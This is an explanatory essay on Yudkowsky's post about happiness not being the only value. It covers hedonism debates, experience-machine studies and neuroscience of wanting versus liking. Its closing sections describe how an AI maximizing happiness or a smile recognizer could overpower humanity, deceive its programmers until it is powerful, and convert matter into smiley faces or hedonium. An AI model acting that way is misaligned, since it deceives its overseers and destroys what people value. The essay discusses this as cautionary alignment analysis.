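# Yudkowsky's "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" and the Case Against AI That Maximizes Happiness

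## What the post argues

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. He published it on 22 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning, and it is now on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his posts there. He argues that he values things such as scientific discovery, love and freedom for more than the happiness they bring. Although the essay never mentions AI by name, he wrote it as groundwork for the claim that a machine far more intelligent than people, if instructed to maximize happiness, would produce a future most people would reject.

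The essay begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible, but that he would not voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than scientific work that the work could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Stock seemed surprised, which surprised Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether the feeling was what mattered, not about what the pills could do or how they would feel.

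Here, *happiness* means a pleasant state of mind, whatever causes it, so Stock's pill gives real happiness without the discovery. A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake. *Instrumental value* is the value a thing has as a means to something else, and one thing can have both kinds of value. A *utility function* scores outcomes, and an agent maximizing it picks the option with the highest expected score. That score can depend on anything, though Stock talked as if it depended only on happiness.

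In the discussion under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a commenter named Toby distinguished two versions of hedonism. *Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people ultimately pursue only happiness. *Ethical hedonism* is the claim that only happiness makes a life go well, whatever people in fact pursue. Toby accepted the ethical claim and rejected the psychological one, which is consistent. Yudkowsky does not fully separate the two. He complains of ethicists who argue "as if" all human desires reduce to a desire for ourselves and others to be happy, and names Sam Harris's book *The End of Faith* as an example. He asks what people *should* care about, but nearly all his evidence concerns what he *does* care about, so it bears most directly on psychological hedonism.

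### The only consequence

Yudkowsky begins by conceding that moralists often go wrong by caring about things other than happiness. His example is legislators who outlaw oral sex, when they would have done better to let people enjoy themselves. He also calls it undeniable that people tend to do what makes them happy, but he denies that happiness must therefore be their only reason for doing it.

He has two arguments for this. The first is that if people acted only for their own satisfaction, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness except as a source of a warm glow. This works against an egoist, but not against the view he set out to criticize, which already allows people to care about others' happiness.

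The other argument is better. Suppose Yudkowsky takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the pain relief for its own sake, but he may also want a clear head for writing, and that may be his more important reason. Similarly, a scientist may enjoy making a discovery, but the enjoyment does not show that the scientist placed no value on the discovery itself.

Yudkowsky argues that to reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist must show that happiness is the *only* consequence that counts. It isn't enough to show that happiness plays a part in most decisions, or even that it is the most important consequence in every decision. Let *h(A)* describe all the happiness in an outcome *A*, including who feels it and what kind it is, and let *U(A)* be the outcome's value. If value depends on happiness alone, then *U(A) = U(B)* whenever *h(A) = h(B)*. A single pair of outcomes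 with the same happiness but different values would refute this claim.

Yudkowsky says he found the point in a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, but could not remember which one. They developed it in the second half of their 1998 book *Unto Others* and also wrote shorter pieces on the same theme, one of which he had probably read. They define hedonism as the claim that people's only ultimate desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. The rival view, pluralism, is that people have other ultimate desires as well. A pluralist can therefore admit that pleasure matters in every choice anyone makes.

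Sober and Wilson based their case for pluralism on evolution. A purely hedonistic parent helps a child only because the child's trouble makes the parent feel bad, so the help depends on that feeling occurring every time. A parent who also wants the child to be well for the child's own sake has a second motive to help, and natural selection should favor the more reliable design. Critics have replied that selection could just as well have made the feeling very reliable. Yudkowsky uses Sober and Wilson's standard but not their evolutionary argument.

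### The same feelings, different facts

Yudkowsky uses his examples to look for a pair of outcomes that breaks the rule. In one, a pill gives the joy of discovery without the discovery. Stock's version is stronger than the argument requires, because he promised more joy than real discovery gives, and Yudkowsky still refused.

He then turns to love. In *Star Trek*, a holodeck is a room that produces convincing simulated surroundings and people. The thought of people withdrawing into holodecks and falling for "mindless wallpaper", meaning simulated partners with no inner life, troubles Yudkowsky, even if those people never found out. One commenter objected that our own world might be a simulation, so entering a holodeck would only be moving from one simulation to another. Another replied that this misses the point, because a simulated person who was conscious would be real in the sense that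 matters, and the holodeck partners are not conscious.

Yudkowsky adds a pill that would make him forget he ever entered the holodeck, because a hedonist might suspect that he refuses only to avoid the unpleasant knowledge of being deceived. He still would not go in. He would feel no regret after taking both steps, but he objects to what would then be true of his life.

The last case concerns freedom. Yudkowsky cares whether people reached an outcome by their own efforts. If a hidden puppet master had arranged it, he would think less of how humanity had done with its future, even if everyone's experiences were the same and nobody ever knew. He remarks that this matters when dealing with agents powerful enough to "helpfully tweak" people's futures without their knowledge, which is the closest he comes to mentioning AI.

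Everything Yudkowsky can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. He imagines a screensaver in a closed room, producing beautiful pictures that no one ever sees, and decides that it is worth nothing to him. He compares valuing it to valuing ice cream apart from anyone eating it. His best summary is that full value requires "both the objective and subjective component", such as a genuine discovery and somebody to take joy in it.

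So Yudkowsky treats joy and discovery more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If he simply added their values, a discovery that nobody enjoyed would still be worth something, but in his screensaver example, art that nobody sees has no value. The phrase "full value" leaves room for joy to be worth something on its own, though he never says how much.

Yudkowsky concludes that he has many terminal values, none reducible to the others, among them art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship. As one commenter noticed, showing that some values do not reduce to happiness does not show that there are many terminal values. There might be only two, such as happiness and a wish to be in touch with reality and in control of one's life. The pill, the holodeck and the puppet master could all violate that second value. Yudkowsky also reports only his own preferences, which are enough to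 refute a theory about all human desires but do not establish what anyone else should want.

### Hedons and utilons

Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky must value discovery *because* valuing it makes him happy. One wrote that whenever somebody claims a terminal value he does not share, he tells himself that holding the value must make that person happy. He then conceded that happiness might be a terminal value "by definition, not by evidence", a convention like writing QED at the end of a proof.

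A longer exchange in the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* shows what is wrong with this. It uses two invented units. A *hedon* is a unit of happiness, and a *utilon* is a unit of whatever a person's utility function scores. One commenter could not see the difference. He had told a classmate that people always choose whatever makes them happiest. The classmate replied that he disliked his job but went anyway, to support his son. The commenter answered that having the job and a fed son made the classmate happier than having no job and a starving son. He even said that he would probably die to spare every other mind a year of agony, and that this too was about happiness, because the thought of that world pleased him more.

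Somebody then offered him two situations. In the first, someone important to you dies. In the second, the person lives, but a change to your brain makes it seem that they have died. You feel the same in both. If you value that person's life, the second is better.

Your friend's survival changes how highly you rank the state of the world, but it doesn't change the part of the world you perceive, so it cannot change your happiness. Another commenter made the same point, that the world can improve without affecting me, but my happiness cannot rise unless something affects me. The commenter who had defined happiness as reality matching his utility function accepted this and changed his definition to his *perception* of reality matching it.

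The two commenters then argued about whether even the new definition was right. The other commenter said he had sometimes changed his mind about whether something made the world better, yet seeing it still made him just as happy. He therefore doubted that happiness was simply his ranking of the world applied to what he saw. The first commenter could not imagine having that experience. They ended by agreeing that they meant different things by "happiness".

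The comeback therefore has a problem on either reading. If "happiness" means whatever a person's choices aim at, then everyone pursues happiness, but no possible choice could count against the claim. The claim also doesn't support Stock, since a man who refuses the pill is pursuing happiness in this sense as much as a man who takes it. If "happiness" means a pleasant state of mind, the claim can be false, and anyone who sincerely refuses a pill he expects would make him feel better is a counterexample.

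A hedonist can reply that people choose whatever is most pleasant to *think about* at the moment of choosing. The commenter with the classmate moved towards this view, and Sober and Wilson themselves thought it let hedonism survive thought experiments of this type. On this view, people turn down a life of artificial bliss because the idea upsets them now. Yudkowsky's forgetting pill does not help against it, since he has to decide before he forgets. I do not think he has an answer to this version, but it gives the hedonist little. The idea upsets him because he cares whether his discoveries are real, and if people choose by such feelings, there is no reason to expect them to welcome a future full of pills.

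### Wanting without liking

Whether pleasure is what motivates people is partly an empirical question. Luke Muehlhauser, who later that year became head of the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, took it up in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011). He starts with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which neuroscientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then to send you and the machine into deep space where nobody can interfere. He reports that most people decline. But he grants that people can be wrong about their own desires when they answer such questions, so he turns to neuroscience.

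Researchers distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. They can measure liking without self-reports, because infants and rats both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Muehlhauser argues that wanting can rise or fall without a matching change in liking. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make people want amphetamine and cocaine less but leave the pleasure intact. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no sign of liking it more. He also describes rats that wanted intensely salty solutions the first time their bodies ran short of salt, though they had never before found such a taste pleasant.

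Later research has mostly supported him. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Parkinson's patients, whose dopamine is also depleted, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

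The most striking evidence in the review comes from cocaine users who could press one of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had sampled them equally.

Robinson and Berridge add that an addicted person's urges can persist for months or years after the drug has gone, without withdrawal or distress, and even when the person no longer expects to like the drug much. This counts against psychological hedonism, because the urges persist without pleasure, the expectation of pleasure or any pain to relieve. Robinson and Berridge have a stake in the theory because they proposed it in 1993, and Berridge's experiments also supply much of Muehlhauser's evidence. They say some prominent addiction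 researchers still write as though dopamine caused pleasure.

Other recent work qualifies these findings. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts them but argues that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding a thing is, and that exceptions often arise when drugs, stimulation or addiction disturb the dopamine system. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a literature review, reports that Ferreri and colleagues strengthened people's responses to music with a drug that raises dopamine and weakened them with one that blocks it, which suggests that dopamine does contribute to some pleasures.

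The usual view now, as in *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026), is that wanting and liking depend on overlapping but distinct brain circuits. A brain-imaging study, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), fits that view. One region responded most to cues for juice that people went on to accept, and another to the juice itself. But the experimenters didn't ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice, so the link to liking is an inference.

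Muehlhauser concludes that neuroscience has "confirmed" that we desire more than pleasure. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the wanting in these experiments is very different from what Yudkowsky means by a value, such as friendship or science. The cocaine users did not believe they were choosing cocaine, and many addicts wish to be rid of their craving. Muehlhauser's commenters also pointed out that a better machine could stimulate the wanting circuits along with the liking ones, and that someone looking for a simple goal for an AI could switch from maximizing pleasure to maximizing wanting. Muehlhauser replied that he would then write a separate post against that goal.

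### A fake utility function

About two weeks after publishing the essay, Yudkowsky explained its purpose in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007). He wrote that he had meant to publish a single post at the start of November, about people who think they have found the one simple goal to program into a superintelligence. Each time he tried to write it, he found something he had to explain first, so he spent the month writing preliminary posts on evolution, wishes and terminal values. He mentioned in passing that he included the essay on happiness among them because happiness is one of the false utility functions he runs into more often.

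The delayed post, *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), is about how people defend such goals. His main example is someone who proposes that a superintelligence should maximize complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, the proposer replies that the machine will see how complex the relationship between parent and child is and will encourage it. Yudkowsky objects that a machine that was really looking for complexity would go on to look for something more complex than that relationship. He also argues that the proposer has the justification backwards. The proposer recommends complexity because it will lead mothers to love their children, which shows that he values the love. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love is good *because* it adds complexity, and would stop caring about it if it became simpler.

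He restates the point with bananas. If bananas are your one great principle, you have to defend the claim that sex is worthwhile only when it leads to bananas, even though you would sell more bananas by saying that they lead to better sex.

The same test applies to happiness. People who say that an AI should maximize it tend to add that there will of course be friendship, art and discovery, since these make people happy. They are advertising happiness by pointing to the goods Yudkowsky listed. This argument is a shrewd diagnosis of what the speaker cares about, but it is weaker as a refutation. A person may mention friendship only because the listener cares about it, and it is not dishonest to check a moral theory against cases everyone agrees on.

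Yudkowsky's institute collected his posts in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* and put the essay on happiness in a chapter titled "Fake Preferences". *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of the collection, describes the chapter as a set of posts on failed theories of human value. Happiness is a harder case than complexity or bananas because serious people do defend it in the right direction. In the comments under the original post, Toby wrote that when we ask whether we would still want most of these things if they brought us no happiness, we find that we would not.

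## Whether anything besides happiness makes a life good

Toby, the commenter who accepted ethical hedonism, was Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. He objected that Yudkowsky had shown only what he would choose, not what he should choose. Another commenter noticed that the conversation with Stock resembled a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, which many philosophers then regarded as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

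### The experience machine

Nozick described his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside, you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and he expected most people to refuse. He thought they would refuse because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a world that people did not make.

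The argument against hedonism goes like this:

1. If only the way a life feels from the inside makes it good for the person living it, you would be better off in the machine, because the experiences there are better.
2. Most people would not plug in.
3. The best explanation is that they care about something besides how their lives feel, such as contact with reality.
4. The best explanation of why so many people care about this for its own sake is that it really is good for them.
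5. So the way a life feels is not all that makes it good.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* prefers this version to a stricter one that infers what is valuable directly from what most people value. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. The weaker version would fail, however, if there were a better explanation of the refusals.

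Nozick asks what is good for the person who plugs in, and he sets other people's needs aside. Yudkowsky also asks what future he wants for everyone. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he refuses the holodeck because it is not where he is trying to steer the future. People often give up things that would be good for them for the sake of a cause, so a hedonist about wellbeing (how good a life is for the person living it) can agree with him about that, accept everything he reports about his own choices, and still think that life in a holodeck would be best for the person inside.

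### Better off with the pill you refused

Ord accepted that Yudkowsky's life would go better if somebody slipped the pill into his drink, even though Yudkowsky could quite coherently fight to avoid it. Ord was setting aside the benefit of real discoveries to other people. Similarly, some people never go to the dentist although they would be better off if they went, and we can't judge whether they need treatment from how strongly they refuse it.

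But a person who avoids the dentist will usually admit, when calm, that treatment would do him good. Yudkowsky knows exactly what the pill does, has thought about it, and still doesn't agree that it would do him good. In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions* two weeks later, Ord wrote that utilitarians think happiness is good even for a person who shuns it all his life. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't simply reply "No" to someone who tells him that happiness is all that is good for him, whether he believes it or not. It is strange to call something good for a person who would reject it after full reflection.

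Ord replied that Yudkowsky had argued only against a claim related to hedonism, which left the question of hedonism itself undecided. That is a fair assessment of the essay, but it gives nobody a reason to believe hedonism. When another commenter asked Ord for his reasons, he gave three, though he said he was not completely convinced.

### Ord's case for hedonism

He began with his test of whether we would still want a thing if it brought us no happiness. He thought that people who say yes have failed to imagine the case with no happiness at all.

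In this test, little value remains once the happiness is removed. Hedonism predicts this result, but so does Yudkowsky's view that full value needs both a real discovery and somebody's joy in it. Telling the two views apart requires keeping the happiness and removing the discovery. The philosopher Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one full of real love and real scientific discoveries and the other spent in a machine. Most people seem to think the real one is better. This comparison does not require anyone to imagine happiness being absent, so Ord's explanation of his opponents' mistake does not apply.

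Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, keeps much of what is attractive in Ord's test. He imagines a woman, Eva, who believes that walking to work through the park is good for her because her parents always said so, but who has never taken any pleasure in it. Pallies argues, in line with Ord's test, that she would lose nothing if she gradually lost this belief. But he thinks that when people take pleasure in something, the thing itself is good for them, in addition to the pleasure. He describes a new violinist who loves the idea of an attentive audience but concentrates so hard on playing that she never learns whether anyone listened. Pallies thinks it is better for her if people listened, even though she feels the same either way.

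On this view, a pill can give you the good of pleasure but not the good of having discovered something. Pallies says the view is not hedonism and calls the experience machine hedonism's most serious problem.

He contrasts it with a view Fred Feldman has described, on which pleasure is the only good but pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in something false. In one version it is worth ten times as much. A pill would then be the better choice only if it gave more than ten times the joy of a real discovery, and the pill Stock described was supposed to give a great deal of joy. This view is still a form of hedonism, but it allows two people who feel exactly the same to have lives of different value, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

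Ord would not accept Feldman's adjustment, because he held that nothing can make your life better unless it affects your mental states, so what somebody else does in private, for example, makes no difference to how well your life goes. If so, he argued, happiness is the best explanation of what makes some mental states better than others. Ord made a related point later, when Yudkowsky was writing about "fun", by asking whether a person could have the same brain state in two situations but different amounts of fun.

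The usual counterexample comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another feels exactly the same, but everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. Most people think the first man has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, reply to comparisons like Crisp's that the real life also does some good in the world, and that our moral approval of it distorts our judgment about which life is better for the person living it. This reply works less well against Kagan's example, because both businessmen could do the same amount of good.

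Ord's principle does sound right when stated generally. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers says that non-philosophers answer confidently when he asks whether an event can affect how well their lives go if they never feel its effects. They often then contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs. Because these intuitions are so unstable, the general one gives hedonism little support, and the one about the insult is only weak evidence against it.

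Ord's remaining reason was that the main rival, preference theory, counts too many things as good for a person. It holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. Ord and his wife each want the other's life to go well, even if they never find out whether it did, so the theory may count each of them twice. It is also unclear how the theory should treat a man who wants to drive a Ferrari because he wrongly believes that Ferraris are safer. Ord suspected that excluding all the unsuitable preferences would lead back to hedonism.

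That doesn't follow. We can handle the married couple example by counting only preferences about one's own life, and the Ferrari example by counting only what a person wants for its own sake, which in this case is safety at most. Neither rule refers to happiness, and Yudkowsky's wish to make real discoveries meets both.

Preference theories have a different problem. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that they escape Nozick's objection. One difficulty is that some people *want* to plug in, and the theory implies that they would be better off if they did. By this theory, Yudkowsky should refuse the pill and Stock should take it. Anyone who thinks that Stock would be making a mistake has to say that discovery is good for people whether they want it or not.

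### Turning the machine around

Other philosophers began to test whether people refuse the machine for the reason Nozick gave. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Each version of the story was given to 24 students. In one version, their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 87% preferred to stay in the machine, which is unsurprising on any theory. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half still preferred to stay.

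Life in Monaco would have been both real and very pleasant, so neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains why anyone would stay in the machine. In another version, De Brigard told people only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay. He concluded that people dislike leaving the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality once they imagined themselves already inside, but that figure comes from the prison version.

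De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) gives the example of students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling out a survey. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. One can test for the bias by reversing which option is the status quo and seeing whether people's answers reverse too. Ord and Nick Bostrom proposed this test in 2006, the year before Ord's exchange with Yudkowsky.

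Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's groups were too small and that the students in them had a good reason to stay in the machine, since they would lose every relationship they had by leaving. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, summarizes Smith as arguing that it is rational to hold on to people and places you value. Smith also ran his own version of the study on a more varied sample from two countries, emphasizing that people who left would have to start their lives again, and 71% chose to stay.

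If Smith is right, the result is awkward for Nozick, because the friends people refuse to leave are inside the machine. But it doesn't help the hedonist either. Someone who turns down a millionaire's life in Monaco to keep his old friends seems to want those particular friends, not just as much pleasure as possible.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy, giving each student one of seven stories. With Nozick's original, 66 of 79 chose reality. The story designed to be least biased was about a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. The students had to say which choice was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland, whose experiment appears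 below, reports 82 respondents, but Weijers gives 77 in his notes, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks this shift into steps. When he removed distractions from the story but students still chose for themselves, the share choosing the machine rose by 16 percentage points, to about a third. Having them choose for a stranger added another 12 points, and giving the stranger a past spent half in the machine added 12 more. That last increase is the best estimate of the effect of status quo bias alone, and it is much smaller than the whole shift.

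He then surveyed American online workers. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% accepted. So family and friends are a large part of why people refuse. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on love and friendship better than Nozick's emphasis on reality, though Yudkowsky would be dismayed that so many were content with simulated versions of their families.

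In all these stories the machine offers more happiness, so people who choose it might still care about reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 online participants, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

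The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this study because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The criticism is too harsh. Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the boxes.

A better objection is that choosing the real life in this story means giving up nothing. Even somebody who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life, in case hedonism is false. But most participants wrote that reality matters in itself, which is not what a cautious hedonist would write.

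### How much the bias explains

Suppose Nozick's machine adds an amount of happiness *p*. A person gives weight *r* to whatever else he values about real life and, because of status quo bias, extra weight *s* to the familiar option, all measured in the same units. He refuses the machine if *r + s > p*. If *s* is large enough, he refuses even when *r* is zero, so his refusal alone doesn't show that reality matters to him. Status quo bias therefore weakens the third step of Nozick's argument, a premise that many philosophers relied on and that needs evidence.

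In the story about Boris, *s* should be close to zero, so people choose reality only if *r > p*. About 45% did so, although *p* was large. Those who chose the machine had *r < p*, but their *r* could still be well above zero. Rowland set both *p* and *s* to about zero and found that nine in ten people had an *r* above zero. He suggests that many people think pleasure is the most important good but not the only one. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were so much more willing to leave for Monaco than for prison.

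Some refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine are probably due to confusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the people who refused in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made such mistakes or imagined things not in the story, compared with 39% of other people.

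De Brigard (2025) still makes the argument from bias in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But real people control most of the other characters in Second Life, so it is a poor comparison for a machine in which you are alone.

The experiments also bear on Ord's complaint. Yudkowsky reported what he would choose, whereas Weijers and Rowland asked what was best for Boris, which is a question about wellbeing. Many participants gave an answer that is wrong if hedonism is true. Ord can reply that they are mistaken, but then he has to explain the mistake. Silverstein tries to explain it in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for reality. Even if it does, how we came to desire something doesn't settle whether it is worth having. Someone may first take up the violin to please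 a parent and later be right to value the music.

None of these machines is much like Stock's pill. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, came closer by offering some participants an "experience pill" that gives pleasure without replacing the world around them. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. Stock's pill still differs because it was supposed to give the joy of a discovery, and a scientist who took it would either know that he had discovered nothing or believe something false. One of Yudkowsky's commenters doubted that such a pill could work, since the mind would search for the accomplishment and not find it. If it did work, these figures suggest that many people would take it.

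## What an AI told to maximize happiness would do

An AI told to maximize happiness could go wrong in two ways. It might maximize a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for happiness such as smiles, and fill the world with smiles while nobody is happy. Or it might produce an enormous amount of real happiness and nothing else. Even someone who thinks only happiness matters would call the first outcome a disaster, but objecting to the second requires valuing something else as well, as Yudkowsky did in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*.

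Yudkowsky had been arguing about such outcomes for years before he wrote that essay, mainly with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin.

### The smiley faces

In 2001 Hibbard published a proposal for making superintelligent machines safe. He thought we should give them emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans, instead of constraining them with laws. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior had led to it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and be guided by their predictions.

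On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list that "euphoride", apparently an imaginary drug, would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. The mannequins would feel nothing, whereas people on euphoride might be very happy.

The next day Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex for seeking immediate rewards, not intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, predicts the long-term effects of its behavior. It would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. Babies start with simple values about warmth and milk, and these grow into a rich love for their mothers.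 Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

But an AI that predicts well will discover things that raise its score more than family and friends do. Hibbard loves his wife, and not only the sound of her voice, so he doesn't replace her with a recording. The baby is a better example, since simple rewards do seem to help produce love in people. But evolution has also shaped babies' brains for family life, and Hibbard simply asserted that any truly intelligent AI would develop the same way.

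Three years later Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation of the proposal. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He added that he had revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating its idea of human happiness, and agreement from the people it recognized would reinforce what it learned.

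In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that "fooled" was the wrong word. The AI *is* the code, not something separate that reads the code and checks whether it does what the programmers meant. If its goal is to produce whatever its recognizer counts as a smile, then it succeeds by making molecular smiley faces. The programmers cannot train this out of it in advance, since a young AI cannot make such things and so never learns that they don't count. Once it can make them, a few frowning programmers will count for very little against a galaxy of smiles. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

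He gave the argument in more detail in *Magical Categories* (2008). He begins with a story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly, including ones it had not seen in training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

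A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of training photographs is consistent with a vast number of them. Two concepts may classify every photograph in the set the same way, though only one of them includes molecular smiley faces. Which concept the AI learns depends on how it generalizes, and the photographs do not determine that.

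This shows that training examples cannot guarantee that an AI learns the right concept, but not that it is likely to learn the wrong one. Learners do not choose concepts at random, and children manage to learn what a smile is. The more serious danger comes from what the AI does with the concept. A recognizer that makes one mistake in a million would be excellent for sorting photographs. But a superintelligence that maximizes the recognizer's score will search through everything it could build for whatever scores highest. If some lifeless object scores higher than a happy person, the superintelligence will probably find that object.

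In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. The AI would behave well as long as pleasing its programmers was the only way to get smiles. Once it had nanotechnology of its own, it would tear off someone's face, fix it in a permanent smile and "start xeroxing". One commenter replied that the programmers' smiles would be trivial compared with what the AI could produce later, so its main reason for behaving well would be to trick them. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version would end just as badly, with the AI mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

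Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a happy person, and it would surely also know which he wanted. But Yudkowsky was right that this knowledge would not by itself change the AI's goal. His last example is less fair to Hibbard, who wanted machines to recognize happiness and meant to use faces and voices as evidence of it. If the training succeeded and the AI valued happiness itself rather than its signs, mannequins and copied faces would be worthless to it, but the drug would still have value.

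### Real happiness and nothing else

If Hibbard's engineers built an AI that could measure happiness without error, it might turn to *wireheading*. This means producing pleasure directly, for example by stimulating the brain, without the events that normally cause it. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay arguing for the idea, describes wireheads as beings that have altered their own reward systems so that they are always happy. The AI's stimulation would have to produce liking and not just wanting, or the AI would be maximizing a proxy for happiness.

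*Hedonium*, also called utilitronium, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Unlike a wirehead, who is still a person with a brain that somebody has to keep alive, hedonium need not contain anyone we would recognize as a person. LessWrong describes it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss, and suggests that an AI programmed to maximize happiness might fill the universe with it.

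Suppose an AI told to maximize happiness has 1,000 units of energy and can spend them on ordinary lives, on brains wired for pleasure, or on minimal programs that do nothing except feel bliss.

| What the AI makes | Energy for each | Number | Happiness of each | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Wired brains | 2 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Minimal bliss programs | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

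If each item uses *c* units of energy and has happiness *h*, then *E* units of energy produce a total happiness of *E × h/c*. The AI therefore uses all its energy on whatever has the highest *h/c*. It will not keep even a few ordinary lives for variety, because the energy that gives one such life 1 unit of happiness could run 1,000 programs with a total of 10,000 units.

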